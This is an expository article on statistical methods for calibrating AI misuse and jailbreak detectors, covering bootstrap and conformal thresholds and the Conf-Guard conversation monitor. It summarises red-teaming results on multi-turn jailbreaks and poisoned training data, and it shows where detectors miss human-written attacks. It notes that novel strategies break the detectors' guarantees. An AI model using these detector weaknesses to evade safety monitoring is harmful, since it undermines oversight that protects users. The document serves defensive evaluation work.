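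An approximate formula shows when the threshold's error is large enough to worry about. With $m$ attacks, $n$ benign prompts, a true recall of $R$ and a false positive rate of $\alpha$, the variance of measured recall is roughly

$$\frac{R(1-R)}{m} + \left(\frac{f_1}{f_0}\right)^2 \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}$$

where $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the densities of attack scores and benign scores at the threshold. The left-hand term is the familiar binomial variance. In the other term, $f_1/f_0$ is the number of percentage points of recall that the detector gains for each extra point of false positives.

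In the running example, the attack sample contributes a standard deviation of 3.4 points if true recall is 95%. The benign sample contributes 0.22 points multiplied by $f_1/f_0$. If this ratio is 5, meaning that recall rises by five points for each point of false positives, the benign sample contributes 1.1 points and the combined standard deviation is 3.6. When the ratio is above about 15, the benign sample contributes more uncertainty than the attack sample. The ratio averaged about 40 in the case from Tehabsim and colleagues where recall jumped from 11% to 100%.

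### Origins in diagnostic medicine

Medical researchers had the same problem with blood tests and other measurements that give a number. They often choose a cut-off that gives, say, 90% specificity among healthy people and then measure the test's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects. In 1987, Linnet showed that treating the estimated cut-off as exact could lower the coverage of a confidence interval for sensitivity far below its stated level. The variance formula above comes from Linnet's correction.

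That formula requires estimates of both densities at the threshold, which are hard to get from small samples. In *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity of a Quantitative Diagnostic Test*, Platt, Hanley and Yang (2000) used the bootstrap to avoid estimating the densities. Their BCa interval had better coverage than Linnet's in simulations, especially when test results were not normally distributed.

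Zhou and Qin (2003), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity at a Fixed Level of Specificity*, found that the BCa interval could still fail badly. With 20 sick and 20 healthy patients, a specificity of 80% and a true sensitivity of 93%, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 71% of the time. In a real dataset of 21 patients with melanoma and 51 with benign lesions, the measured sensitivity was 71% at a specificity of 90%, but the BCa interval ran from 100% to 100%, which excludes the measured value.

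Their own method resamples both groups but adds about two catches and two misses to every resample, as the Agresti–Coull interval does. The interval is the mean of the resampled sensitivities plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. In the simulation where BCa had 71% coverage, this interval had 92.6%. For the melanoma data it ran from 28.5% to 93.4%, a more believable range for 21 patients.

Zhou and Qin's method gives an interval of about 82% to 98% for the running example with the same three borderline attacks. A developer who wants a two-sample interval should probably prefer this to the percentile version, whose upper end is 100% despite two known misses. But Zhou and Qin warned that even their method was unsatisfactory when samples were small and the true sensitivity was 95% or more, and both conditions apply to a good misuse detector tested on 40 attacks.

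### Where resampling fails

If the detector catches all 40 attacks, resampling only the attacks gives a detection rate of 100% every time, so the bootstrap interval is 100% to 100%. Resampling the benign prompts as well widens the interval only if some attacks score close enough to the threshold for a resampled threshold to miss them. Zhou and Qin's interval adds imaginary misses, but if every resample catches all 40 attacks, the standard deviation is still zero and the interval is a single point at 95.6%.

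Merill, Chang and colleagues, in *Estimating Negative Likelihood Ratio Confidence When Test Sensitivity is 100%*, developed a bootstrap for medical tests that missed nobody in the sample. For recall at a fixed threshold, the exact limit of 92.8% is simpler.

The bootstrap fails in a different way when the threshold is near the edge of the data. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, the developer would use the second-highest of the 2,000 benign scores. In a fresh set of 2,000 benign prompts, the second-highest score would exceed every score in the original set about a quarter of the time, but a resample can never contain a score above the original maximum. The bootstrap therefore leaves out the highest thresholds, which would reduce recall the most.

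The same thing happens at the low end of the scores when the developer sets the threshold from the attacks. If the threshold is the third-lowest of 40 attack scores, a fresh sample would put it below the lowest attack score in the old sample about 12% of the time, which no bootstrap resample can do.

Repeated values also cause problems. Recall on 40 attacks can change only in steps of 2.5 points, and many resampled thresholds are identical. Some detectors also give many inputs exactly the same score. Suppose 15 of the 2,000 benign prompts score above 0.9 and another 60 score exactly 0.9. A threshold of 0.9 flags 75 prompts, or 3.75%. Any higher threshold flags at most 15, or 0.75%, so no threshold flags exactly 1% of the benign prompts.

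*An Exploratory Pilot Analysis of Paired PD-L1 and Siglec-15 SPR Sensorgrams* (2026), a study of possible cancer markers, set its cut-offs using only ten healthy patients and flagged scores strictly above the cut-off. When scores are tied, this rule can produce fewer false positives than the budget allows. The Beta formula at the start of this section doesn't hold with ties, so a developer should count how many benign prompts share the threshold score.

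A smoothed bootstrap can reduce repetition by adding a little random noise to each resampled score. *Adaptive Thresholds for Monitoring and Screening in Imbalanced Samples* (2025) used this method to check thresholds for a diabetes test. The noise was normally distributed with standard deviation $1.59\,s\,N^{-1/5}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the data and $N$ is the number of draws.

Adding too much noise can bias a threshold that is far out in the tail. For 2,000 benign scores that follow a normal distribution, that formula would add noise about a third as large as the spread of the scores. A threshold set to flag 1% of the noisy scores would flag only about 0.7% of the real ones. Much smaller noise would avoid this bias but wouldn't produce the extreme scores that the sample lacks.

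A cruder method gives a lower limit on recall that works even with no misses. By the Beta formula, a threshold at the 12th-highest of 2,000 benign scores has a true false positive rate below 1% with 97.5% confidence. The developer counts the attacks that score at or above this threshold and calculates a one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit on recall with 97.5% confidence. Recall at a true 1% false positive rate is at least as high as recall at this stricter threshold. The false positive bound and the recall limit each have at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the limit holds for recall at a true 1% false positive rate with at least 95% confidence.

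If all 40 attacks pass the stricter threshold, the limit is 91.2%. If 38 pass, it is 83.1%. If the three borderline attacks then fail, leaving 35, it falls to 73.2%. The method can also be used to check whether the benign set is too small. With 2,000 benign prompts, even setting the threshold at the highest score can't guarantee a false-positive rate below 0.1% at this confidence level. That would take about 3,700 prompts.

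### Errors in the score itself

A bootstrap interval reflects only the error from steps that the developer repeats in each resample. If the developer used the data to fit the detector, standardise its scores or choose its inputs, they have to repeat those steps each time. The cancer-marker study resampled a fixed table of scores 5,000 times, and it warns that its intervals leave out the error from refitting. *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (2026) tested a method that first estimates how to transform the scores, and found that keeping that estimate fixed across resamples could make the intervals miss the true value much more often than stated.

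The same concern applies to jailbreak detectors that learn what normal prompts look like from a few examples. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) built one that reduces each prompt to 15 numbers taken from a language model's activations. It gives a high score to prompts far from both ordinary harmless prompts and plainly harmful ones. Measuring that distance requires a covariance matrix, which describes how the 15 numbers vary together. Derya and Sunar estimated the matrix from between 10 and 100 prompts of each kind and tested each version of the detector on 164 attacks made with one technique.

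| Calibration prompts of each kind | Threshold | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.03 | 79.3% |
| 20 | 5.19 | 100% |
| 30 | 4.80 | 97.0% |
| 50 | 4.49 | 100% |
| 100 | 4.71 | 100% |

With ten prompts of each kind, the covariance estimate was unreliable, and ordinary prompts also appeared to lie far from normal. Keeping the false positive rate near 5% then required a threshold more than twice as high, and the detector missed 34 attacks. With 20 or more prompts, it caught at least 97% of attacks.

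Twenty may not be enough for other detectors, because the number needed depends on how many quantities the detector estimates, and these attacks all used one technique. Derya and Sunar also set each threshold using the harmless and harmful test prompts, so the table shows the effect of a poor score more than the effect of a poorly estimated threshold. The bootstrap would be unreliable at the smallest size, because a resample of ten prompts contains only six or seven different ones on average, which makes its covariance estimate even less stable than the original sample's.

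### Optimism from choosing and testing on the same attacks

Measuring recall on the same attacks used to choose the threshold biases the estimate upward, because the threshold is fitted to the scores those particular attacks happened to receive. Widening the interval does not correct this bias.

Suppose the developer chooses the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is recall minus the false positive rate. Catching one of the 40 attacks adds 2.5 points to recall, and flagging one of the 2,000 benign prompts adds 0.05 points to the false positive rate. Lowering the threshold to catch one more attack therefore raises the index as long as it flags fewer than 50 extra benign prompts. If one of the two missed attacks scored just below the current threshold, the developer would lower the threshold to catch it and report 39 of 40. If that attack had scored a little lower, the developer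 would have left the threshold where it was. The next 40 attacks will have slightly different scores, and the threshold won't fit them as well.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with real data in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. The PHQ-9 is a nine-question survey, and doctors offer further assessment to people who score at or above a cutoff. The researchers pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression, and treated the pool as the whole population. In that population, the Youden index was highest at a cutoff of 8, where sensitivity was 80.4%.

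They then drew 1,000 simulated studies at each of four sizes, found the best cutoff for each study, and compared the study's sensitivity at that cutoff with the 80.4%. The table gives the average difference in percentage points. The numbers of depressed participants are expected values, based on the roughly 10% of the pool who had depression.

| Participants | Depressed participants | Overstatement with each study's best cutoff (95% interval) | Difference with the cutoff fixed at 8 |
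|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.4 (5.7 to 7.1) | −0.8 |
| 200 | 20 | 4.9 (4.3 to 5.5) | 0.2 |
| 500 | 51 | 2.2 (1.8 to 2.6) | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 102 | 1.8 (1.5 to 2.1) | −0.1 |

Specificity stayed within one point of its true value at every sample size because there were far more healthy participants. In studies of 100 participants, the chosen cutoffs ranged from 2 to 21, and the cutoff was 8 in only 17% of them. With 1,000 participants, the range narrowed to between 5 and 11. An earlier study of a postnatal depression questionnaire found a similar pattern, with sensitivity overstated by seven points at 100 participants and one point at 1,000.

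The bias comes from having few positive cases, so a developer's attacks should be compared with the number of depressed participants. Forty attacks correspond to about 400 participants in total, where the overstatement would be between 2.2 and 4.9 points. This is only a rough guide, because misuse detectors work at much lower false positive rates than a depression survey, and the bias depends on how the developer chooses the threshold and how many attacks score near it. Still, an error of three points would matter for a detector with a reported recall of 95%, because the true miss rate would be 8% rather than 5%.

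The PHQ-9 results also suggest that such errors are common in published research. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, with a median of about 20 depressed participants per study. The best cutoff differed from the standard one in 76% of the studies, and in 40% of those, the researchers recommended their own cutoff for their population. Chance could explain much of this variation in cutoffs.

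### Avoiding the bias with 40 attacks

Using a prespecified threshold is the simplest remedy. When every simulated PHQ-9 study used the same cutoff of 8, the average error in sensitivity was less than one point at all four sizes. The running example already uses a prespecified threshold, so the developer can use all 40 attacks to measure recall. The drawback is that the developer can't adjust the threshold to the attacks. The protection against bias also disappears if the developer dislikes the measured recall and tries another false positive budget.

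Developers who do want attacks to influence the threshold can split the sample. *TRUST* (2026) describes this for a system that dismisses low-risk breast cancer screenings. The researchers chose each threshold on one part of their data, then applied it once to a separate 80% and calculated the Clopper–Pearson bound only there. Splitting removes the bias completely, but with only 40 attacks it makes the interval much wider. If the developer uses 20 to choose the threshold and the detector catches 19 of the other 20, the 95% interval for recall is about 25 points wide, compared with 16 if all 40 were used to measure recall and the detector caught the same proportion.

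Splitting the sample also makes the threshold worse. With 20 attacks in the half used to set it, recall changes in steps of five points, so a 97% target requires catching all 20. Using 80% of the attacks for testing would leave only eight for setting the threshold, and even a 90% target would require catching all eight.

The result also depends on how the sample happens to be split. Suppose the threshold ends up where it was before, with the same two misses among the 40. The measured recall is 100% if both misses fall in the half that sets the threshold (a 24% chance), 95% if one falls in each half (51%) and 90% if both fall in the test half (24%). A developer who tried several splits and reported the best one would reintroduce the bias.

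Cross-validation uses every attack both to choose a threshold and to test one, but never in the same round. The developer divides the attacks into five groups of eight, chooses a threshold with four of the groups and tests it on the fifth. After five rounds, each attack has been used once for testing. If the developer is also choosing between detectors or settings, they have to compare them using only the 32 attacks outside the test group. This requires a second cross-validation within each of the five rounds, which statisticians call nested cross-validation.

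Nested cross-validation removes most of the bias, but it evaluates the procedure for setting the threshold rather than the detector that will be deployed. The five rounds may produce five different thresholds, and the developer will deploy a sixth, based on all 40 attacks. Any two rounds share 24 of their 32 threshold-setting attacks, so the 40 test results are not independent and the binomial intervals are no longer exact.

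| Method | Attacks that set the threshold | Attacks that test it | 95% interval if measured recall is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same attacks for both | 40 | 40 | None valid, because the estimate is too high on average |
| Prespecified threshold | 0 | 40 | 83.1% to 99.4% |
| Half-and-half split | 20 | 20 | 75.1% to 99.9% |
| Nested cross-validation | 32 in each round | 40 over five rounds | No exact interval |

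Levis and colleagues also suggest using the bootstrap to estimate the bias and subtract it. In each resample $b$, the developer chooses a threshold $t_b$, then compares the recall it achieves on the resample, $R_b(t_b)$, with its recall on the original 40 attacks, $R(t_b)$. The average difference over $B$ resamples estimates the optimism:

$$\text{optimism} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left[R_b(t_b) - R(t_b)\right]$$

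This method uses all 40 attacks and corrects the threshold that the developer will deploy. However, each resample shares many attacks with the original set, so the estimate tends to be too small. The method also relies on the same few low-scoring attacks as every other bootstrap calculation.

All of these remedies treat the 40 attacks as independent. Resampling whole families of attacks instead of single prompts would usually give a wider interval. With so few attacks, it is normally best to set the threshold from benign prompts and keep every attack for the test. The developer should use attacks to set the threshold only when they must guarantee a certain recall and can accept whatever false positive rate results.

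## Conformal thresholds that catch a chosen share of attacks

A developer who has to catch 90% of attacks can use split conformal prediction to set the threshold from the 40 attacks in hand. The threshold that catches 90% of those 40 would be slightly too high for new attacks, because it was chosen to fit the sample. Split conformal prediction corrects this by using a slightly lower attack score as the threshold. The correction is valid for any sample size and any distribution of scores.

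*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) traces conformal prediction to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues in the late 1990s. The split version, which dates from 2002, uses separate examples to train a model and to calibrate it. Researchers often use it to produce sets of possible labels, such as a short list of animals that a photo might show, with a guarantee that the set contains the right label at least 90% of the time. A developer who calibrates on attacks alone gets the same guarantee for the label "attack", which means the classifier flags at least 90% of attacks.

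### The rule

Let $n$ be the number of calibration attacks and $\alpha$ the permitted miss rate. The developer calculates

$$k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down, and sets the threshold at the $k$-th lowest attack score.

With 40 attacks and a permitted miss rate of 10%, $\alpha(n+1)$ is 4.1, so $k$ is 4 and the threshold is the fourth-lowest score. The detector catches 37 of the 40 calibration attacks, or 92.5%. It misses a new attack with probability 4/41, or 9.8%.

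Without the correction, the developer would allow four misses among the 40 and use the fifth-lowest score as the threshold, which misses a new attack 12.2% of the time. For a 95% target, the uncorrected threshold is the third-lowest score, with a miss rate of 7.3%, and the conformal threshold is the second-lowest, with a miss rate of 4.9%.

### Why it works

If the new attack comes from the same source as the 40 calibration attacks and no two attacks have the same score, it is equally likely to be in any of the 41 positions when all the attacks are ranked by score. The probability that it has one of the four lowest scores is therefore 4/41.

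The detector misses the new attack exactly when it is among those four. If it scores below the threshold, at most three calibration attacks score lower, which puts it in position four or below. If it scores above the threshold, at least four calibration attacks score lower, which puts it in position five or above. In general,

$$P(\text{miss}) = P(\text{position} \le k) = \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

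The final inequality holds because $k$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down.

Tied scores can only lower the miss rate, because a new attack that scores exactly at the threshold gets flagged. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) uses a conformal test to detect text that a language model has memorised, and it includes a proof that covers ties.

Rounding down makes the threshold slightly stricter than necessary. Without ties, average recall exceeds the target by less than $1/(n+1)$, which is about 2.4 percentage points for 40 attacks.

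### How many attacks a target needs

With 40 attacks and a permitted miss rate of 2%, $\alpha(n+1)$ is 0.82, so $k$ is zero. Even a threshold at the lowest attack score would miss a new attack with probability 1/41, or 2.4%, which is above the permitted 2%. The developer can therefore guarantee 98% recall only by flagging every input.

The rule gives a usable threshold only when $\alpha(n+1)$ is at least 1, which means that

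$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1$$

A 90% recall target therefore needs at least 9 attacks, 95% needs 19, 98% needs 49 and 99% needs 99. The table shows which attack score becomes the threshold.

| Calibration attacks | 90% recall | 95% recall | 98% recall | 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 2nd lowest | Lowest | Flag everything | Flag everything |
| 40 | 4th lowest | 2nd lowest | Flag everything | Flag everything |
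| 60 | 6th lowest | 3rd lowest | Lowest | Flag everything |
| 99 | 10th lowest | 5th lowest | 2nd lowest | Lowest |
| 400 | 40th lowest | 20th lowest | 8th lowest | 4th lowest |

The conformal rule's minimum number of attacks for 95% recall is well below the 59, all caught, that a developer needs to claim 95% recall with 95% confidence. The rule needs fewer because its guarantee is weaker, holding only on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn.

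In the running example, the share of benign prompts flagged can rise sharply with the target. The detector's two misses are the two lowest-scoring attacks, so the fourth-lowest attack score is above the current threshold. Suppose again that three of the caught attacks score between the 15th- and 16th-highest benign prompts. The fourth-lowest attack is one of those three, and a threshold at its score flags 15 of the 2,000 benign prompts, or 0.75%.

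To guarantee 95% recall, the threshold has to drop to the second-lowest attack score, which belongs to one of the missed attacks. If that attack scored the same as the 300th-highest benign prompt, the detector would flag 15% of benign prompts, 20 times as many as with a 90% guarantee.

### What exchangeability requires

The proof assumes that the new attack is equally likely to be in any position. This is true if the 41 attacks are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are some dependent ones. For example, if a developer draws 41 prompts at random from a collection of 500 without replacement, each draw changes what is left for the next, but every order is equally likely.

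Training the detector on the calibration attacks violates the assumption, because the detector will tend to score those attacks higher than new ones, and the threshold will then be too high. A developer who needs attacks for both training and calibration has to divide them, and with only 40 attacks, each set will be small.

Angelopoulos and Bates describe two ways to avoid this. Full conformal prediction adds each new input to the 40 attacks, retrains the detector on all 41 and checks where the new input ranks. This uses every attack but requires retraining for each input, which is impractical for a busy service. Cross-conformal prediction retrains the detector only a few times, on different parts of the data.

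Attack families can also break the assumption. Suppose attacks in the same family get almost identical scores, and the next attack comes from a sixth family, drawn from the same population as the first five. The threshold is the fourth-lowest of the 40 scores, which belongs to the lowest-scoring family. The new family is equally likely to rank anywhere among the six, so it scores below all the others with probability 1/6. The miss rate is then about 17% instead of the intended 10%, because the 40 attacks carry only about as much information as five.

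*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) examines this problem for detectors of faulty machines and fake media, which may encounter types of machines or fake-media generators absent from the calibration data. One remedy it tests is to calculate a threshold for each known group and use the most cautious one. This prevents a majority of easy cases from outweighing one hard group, but it gives no formal guarantee for new groups. In the running example, a developer couldn't apply the conformal rule to each family separately for a 90% target, because the rule needs nine attacks and each family has only eight.

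Attackers who learn what the detector catches will change their prompts, and the new prompts will probably score lower than the calibration attacks. Reweighting the calibration scores can correct for this only if the developer knows roughly how the attacks have changed.

### What the guarantee leaves open

A conformal threshold doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate. Suppose a detector gives every input a random score. A threshold at the fourth-lowest of 40 attack scores would catch about 90% of attacks, as guaranteed, but it would also flag about 90% of harmless prompts.

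The guarantee also doesn't apply to each attack family separately. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with two groups of people, one of which makes up 90% of the population. A method that is always right about the larger group and always wrong about the smaller one is right 90% of the time. Likewise, a detector could have 90% recall while missing every attack from one family, and attackers could then switch to that family.

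It also does not guarantee 90% recall for a threshold set from one particular calibration sample. If the 40 attacks happen to be easy to detect, the fourth-lowest score will be too high and true recall will be below 90%, possibly by several points.

### Conf-Guard, a conformal detector for whole conversations

*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) applies the rule to another kind of malicious data, poisoned training examples, which an attacker plants so that a model will later misbehave. The method compares each suspicious example with a reference set of poisoned ones to limit the share of poisoned examples that pass as clean. The guarantee requires the suspicious example and the reference set to be at least approximately exchangeable.

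Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, applied conformal calibration to jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. An attacker may start with innocent questions and work towards a harmful request, so a detector that examines each message separately can miss the attack. Conf-Guard works as follows:

1. After each turn, which consists of a user's message and the model's answer, the system calculates a score for the conversation so far.
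2. If the score reaches the threshold, the system withholds the latest answer and ends the conversation.
3. For calibration, the developer collects malicious conversations and marks the first harmful answer in each. The system blocks an attack if it halts the conversation before the user sees that answer.
4. The developer chooses the highest threshold that blocks at least $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ of the $n$ calibration conversations.

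(The formulas in *Conf-Guard* use the opposite sign, so a low score there indicates an attack.)

This is the same rule as before. Each malicious conversation in effect has one score, the highest it reaches up to and including the first harmful answer, and the threshold is the $k$-th lowest of these scores. Later scores don't count, because the user has already seen the harmful answer. If the model never gives a harmful answer, the conversation counts as blocked whatever its score.

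Only whole conversations have to be exchangeable, so the turns within one can depend on each other and attackers can change tactics partway through. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could meet this requirement by choosing an attacker at random from a fixed pool for each conversation.

A second version of Conf-Guard scores the user's message before the model answers, which avoids generating an answer that the system may withhold. Its guarantee covers the first malicious message instead of the first harmful answer.

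#### Scores and test data

Zhang and colleagues used two kinds of score. One comes from an existing jailbreak classifier. The other, an outlier score, measures how unusual a turn is by its average distance from the five most similar turns in a collection of benign conversations. Calculating the outlier score requires no examples of attacks.

They also tried combining the two scores by adding them, halting when either reaches its own threshold, or halting only when both do. Halting on either score preserves the guarantee without adjustment. Requiring both makes misses more likely, so each threshold gets only half the permitted miss rate. With 40 attacks and a 10% permitted miss rate, each threshold would then be the second-lowest score instead of the fourth-lowest.

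The researchers found no suitable public dataset, so they had language models attack other language models. The attacking model received one of 13 jailbreak strategies and one of ten topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1 attacked GPT-5. A third source combined attacks by human red-teamers with benign conversations from WildChat.

For each source, the researchers tested the target model with its normal safeguards and in a "high-compliance" version that was easier to jailbreak, which made six datasets. The datasets with machine-written attacks each had 416 malicious conversations for calibration, and the two with human-written attacks had 178 and 168. Language models also labelled the turns. Three people checked a tenth of the jailbreak conversations in three of the datasets and, on average, agreed with 95.5% of the labels.

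Six classifiers supplied scores, including WildGuard and LlamaGuard 3. A seventh, GPT-4.1, gave only yes-or-no verdicts and served as a comparison.

#### Results with 15 to 416 calibration attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and version, each at 201 target rates. They found no violations of the guarantee apart from small dips that chance could explain. This result shows that the system works as designed, but it is weak evidence about real attackers because the calibration and test conversations came from the same source, which made exchangeability close to certain. When they tested strategies absent from the calibration set, the guarantee sometimes failed.

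They then repeated the calibration with 15, 30, 45 or 60 malicious conversations, using the high-compliance Gemini dataset and LlamaGuard 3. The guarantee still held, and the results with 60 were very close to those with all 416. But smaller sets lower the highest recall that the system can guarantee without halting every conversation, from 99.8% with 416 calibration conversations to 98.4% with 60 and 93.8% with 15.

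Each of those tests used a single random subset, which may have been a lucky draw. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew 200 subsets at each size from 5 to 100, recalibrated on each, and measured the share of test attacks that the system blocked. The range containing the middle 95% of results narrowed as the subsets grew, mostly at the smaller sizes. They concluded that a moderate number of malicious conversations is enough.

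This conclusion is reasonable for attacks like those in the dataset. However, every subset came from the same 416 conversations, so the experiment leaves out the variation from collecting new attacks. It also used machine-written attacks, which were much easier to detect than human-written ones.

#### The cost in false refusals

The table gives results for the high-compliance datasets when Conf-Guard added the WildGuard and outlier scores. A false refusal is a benign conversation that the system halts. The second column gives the recall target that led to 5% false refusals, and the remaining columns give the share of test attacks that succeeded at three false refusal rates.

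| Attacks written by | Recall target at 5% false refusals | Success at 1% false refusals | Success at 5% | Success at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers | 44.5% | 75.3% | 47.2% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5% | 22.6% | 12.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0% | 6.3% | 3.4% | 1.4% |

A developer would have to refuse more than 15% of benign conversations to block 90% of the human attacks with this version. At 1% false refusals, the rate in the running example, three-quarters of the human attacks succeeded. These figures are uncertain by up to about ten points because the human test set had only 89 attacks, but the gap between human and machine attacks is far larger.

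Other classifiers gave similar results. At a 5% false refusal rate, the highest target that any version supported was 62.5% for human attacks and 98.5% for machine-written ones. The 62.5% came from the dataset with normal safeguards, where the model itself resisted about half of the attacks, and those attacks count as blocked under the guarantee.

Part of the difference may come from the benign conversations. In the machine-written datasets, a language model asked clear questions about a set topic, while WildChat contains real users' varied and sometimes strange requests. Whatever the cause, a developer who calibrated on GPT-4.1's attacks would have no guarantee against human ones, because the two kinds of attack aren't exchangeable.

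Conformal calibration only selects a point on a score's existing trade-off between misses and false alarms, so improving that trade-off requires a better score. At 5% false refusals on the high-compliance GPT dataset, 28.4% of attacks succeeded against LlamaGuard 3, compared with 9.6% against the outlier score. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to fix the recall target in advance, based on how much risk they can accept.

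### Controlling false alarms instead

The same rule works with benign examples. The developer sets a false positive budget $\alpha$, calculates $k$ from the number of benign prompts, and flags any input that scores above the $k$-th highest benign score. By the same rank argument, a new benign prompt has at most an $\alpha$ chance of being flagged if it is exchangeable with the calibration prompts.

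With 2,000 benign prompts and a 1% budget, $k$ is 20, so the threshold in the running example is already the conformal one if no scores are tied. A new benign prompt scores above the 20th-highest score with probability 20/2,001, just under 1%. If several prompts share the 20th-highest score, the detector must flag only scores strictly above it to keep the guarantee.

The minimum sample sizes are also the same, at 99 benign prompts for a false positive rate of 1% and 999 for 0.1%. Developers can usually collect that many benign prompts easily, so the guarantee is much more practical for false alarms than for misses. But a guarantee on false alarms doesn't control recall. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, a detector for toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages caught 70% of the toxic comments when its threshold was set to flag at most 10% of harmless ones.

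#### Phishing emails

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied this version to detectors of phishing and spam, using 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration. They calculated a conformal p-value for each new email $x$:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration emails scoring at least } s(x)}{n+1}$$

Flagging emails with $p(x) \le \alpha$ is equivalent to using the conformal threshold. With p-values, a company can attach different actions to different levels, such as human review at one level and automatic blocking at a stricter one.

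The table compares this method with an ordinary threshold tuned on a separate validation set. Both had a target false positive rate of 1%.

| Detector | False positive rate, ordinary | False positive rate, conformal | Recall, ordinary | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

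BERT, a small language model trained for the task, gave 1,176 different scores, so the threshold could be set precisely. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 and GPT-4o only 10, so moving the threshold from one score to the next could change both error rates a lot. Averaging three GPT-4o scores for each email gave more finely spaced scores and raised recall from 56.4% to 73.2%, with a false positive rate of 0.5%.

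The guarantee also depended on the source of the emails. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, the false positive rate was 2.1%, about twice the target.

#### Paraphrases of harmless prompts

Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, a paper for the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, uses a different kind of exchangeability, between a prompt and its paraphrases. Rewording a harmless prompt shouldn't make it more suspicious. If the prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable, the original is equally likely to have any rank among their scores. Paraphrase-conformal calibration uses this to set a separate threshold for each prompt.

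Punjabi tested five classifiers: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. The test used paraphrases of 150 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. Ordinary traffic would produce fewer false alarms, because these prompts were chosen to be difficult.

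Calibration reduced false positive rates to between 11% and 23%, but it also reduced detection of attacks from JailbreakBench, a public test set, from 36–100% to 10–42%. Llama Guard 4 caught 42% of the attacks. The other four classifiers caught 10–14%, about the same rate at which they flagged harmless prompts.

The method may explain part of this fall. Paraphrases of a harmful request are usually harmful too, so comparing an attack with its own paraphrases could hide that all of them score high. The results are therefore weak evidence about how the four classifiers would perform with a single threshold calibrated on ordinary benign traffic. They do show that much of a detector's apparent recall can depend on a false positive rate that few services would accept.

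## Guarantees for the calibration set in hand

Conformal thresholds reach their recall target only on average over possible calibration sets. Most developers draw one set, choose a threshold from it and rely on that threshold for months, so an unlucky draw lowers recall for the whole period.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) illustrates the problem with an email classifier, calibrated separately on spam and on legitimate messages with a permitted error rate of 5%. Across eight random choices of training data, the classifier wrongly ruled out "spam" for an average of 5.15% of spam messages, but the figure ranged from 2.9% to 7.9% in individual runs. Some of that spread comes from chance in the test set.

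### How recall varies between calibration sets

Suppose the threshold is the $k$-th lowest of $n$ attack scores, the attacks are independent draws from one population, and no two scores are equal. Pick any miss rate $m$ and consider the lowest-scoring share $m$ of all attacks in the population. The detector's true miss rate exceeds $m$ exactly when the threshold lies above this whole group, which happens when at most $k-1$ of the calibration attacks belong to it. Each calibration attack belongs to it with probability $m$, so

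$$P(\text{miss rate} > m) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{j} m^j (1-m)^{n-j}$$

This sum is the upper tail of a Beta distribution, the same one that the false positive rate follows when benign scores set the threshold. Recall is one minus the miss rate, so

$$\text{true recall} \sim \text{Beta}(n+1-k,\; k)$$

The mean is $1 - k/(n+1)$, the same average that the ranking argument for conformal thresholds gives. The Beta distribution also gives the spread around that mean.

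With 40 attacks and a 90% target, the conformal threshold is the fourth-lowest score. Across calibration sets, true recall follows a Beta(37, 4) distribution, with a mean of 90.2% and a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The middle 95% of calibration sets give a true recall between 79.6% and 97.2%, and 42% of all calibration sets give less than 90%.

| Threshold (40 attacks) | Average recall | Chance that recall is below 90% | Recall reached by 95% of calibration sets |
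|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 97.6% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2nd lowest | 95.1% | 8.0% | 88.7% |
| 3rd lowest | 92.7% | 22% | 85.1% |
| 4th lowest (conformal) | 90.2% | 42% | 81.7% |
| 5th lowest (no correction) | 87.8% | 63% | 78.6% |

The conformal correction therefore removes the bias of the uncorrected threshold but leaves a large chance of falling short of the target. More calibration data narrows the spread of coverage around the target. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 calibration examples enough for most purposes, since coverage with a 90% target then typically falls between 88% and 92%.

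Conf-Guard, the detector for whole conversations, has the same limitation, because Zhang and colleagues proved its guarantee only in expectation. If its scores have no ties and it is calibrated on 60 malicious conversations with a 90% target, there is a 44% chance that its true recall is below 90%. The standard deviation of true recall across calibration sets of this size is 3.8 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for sets as large as the full 416 conversations.

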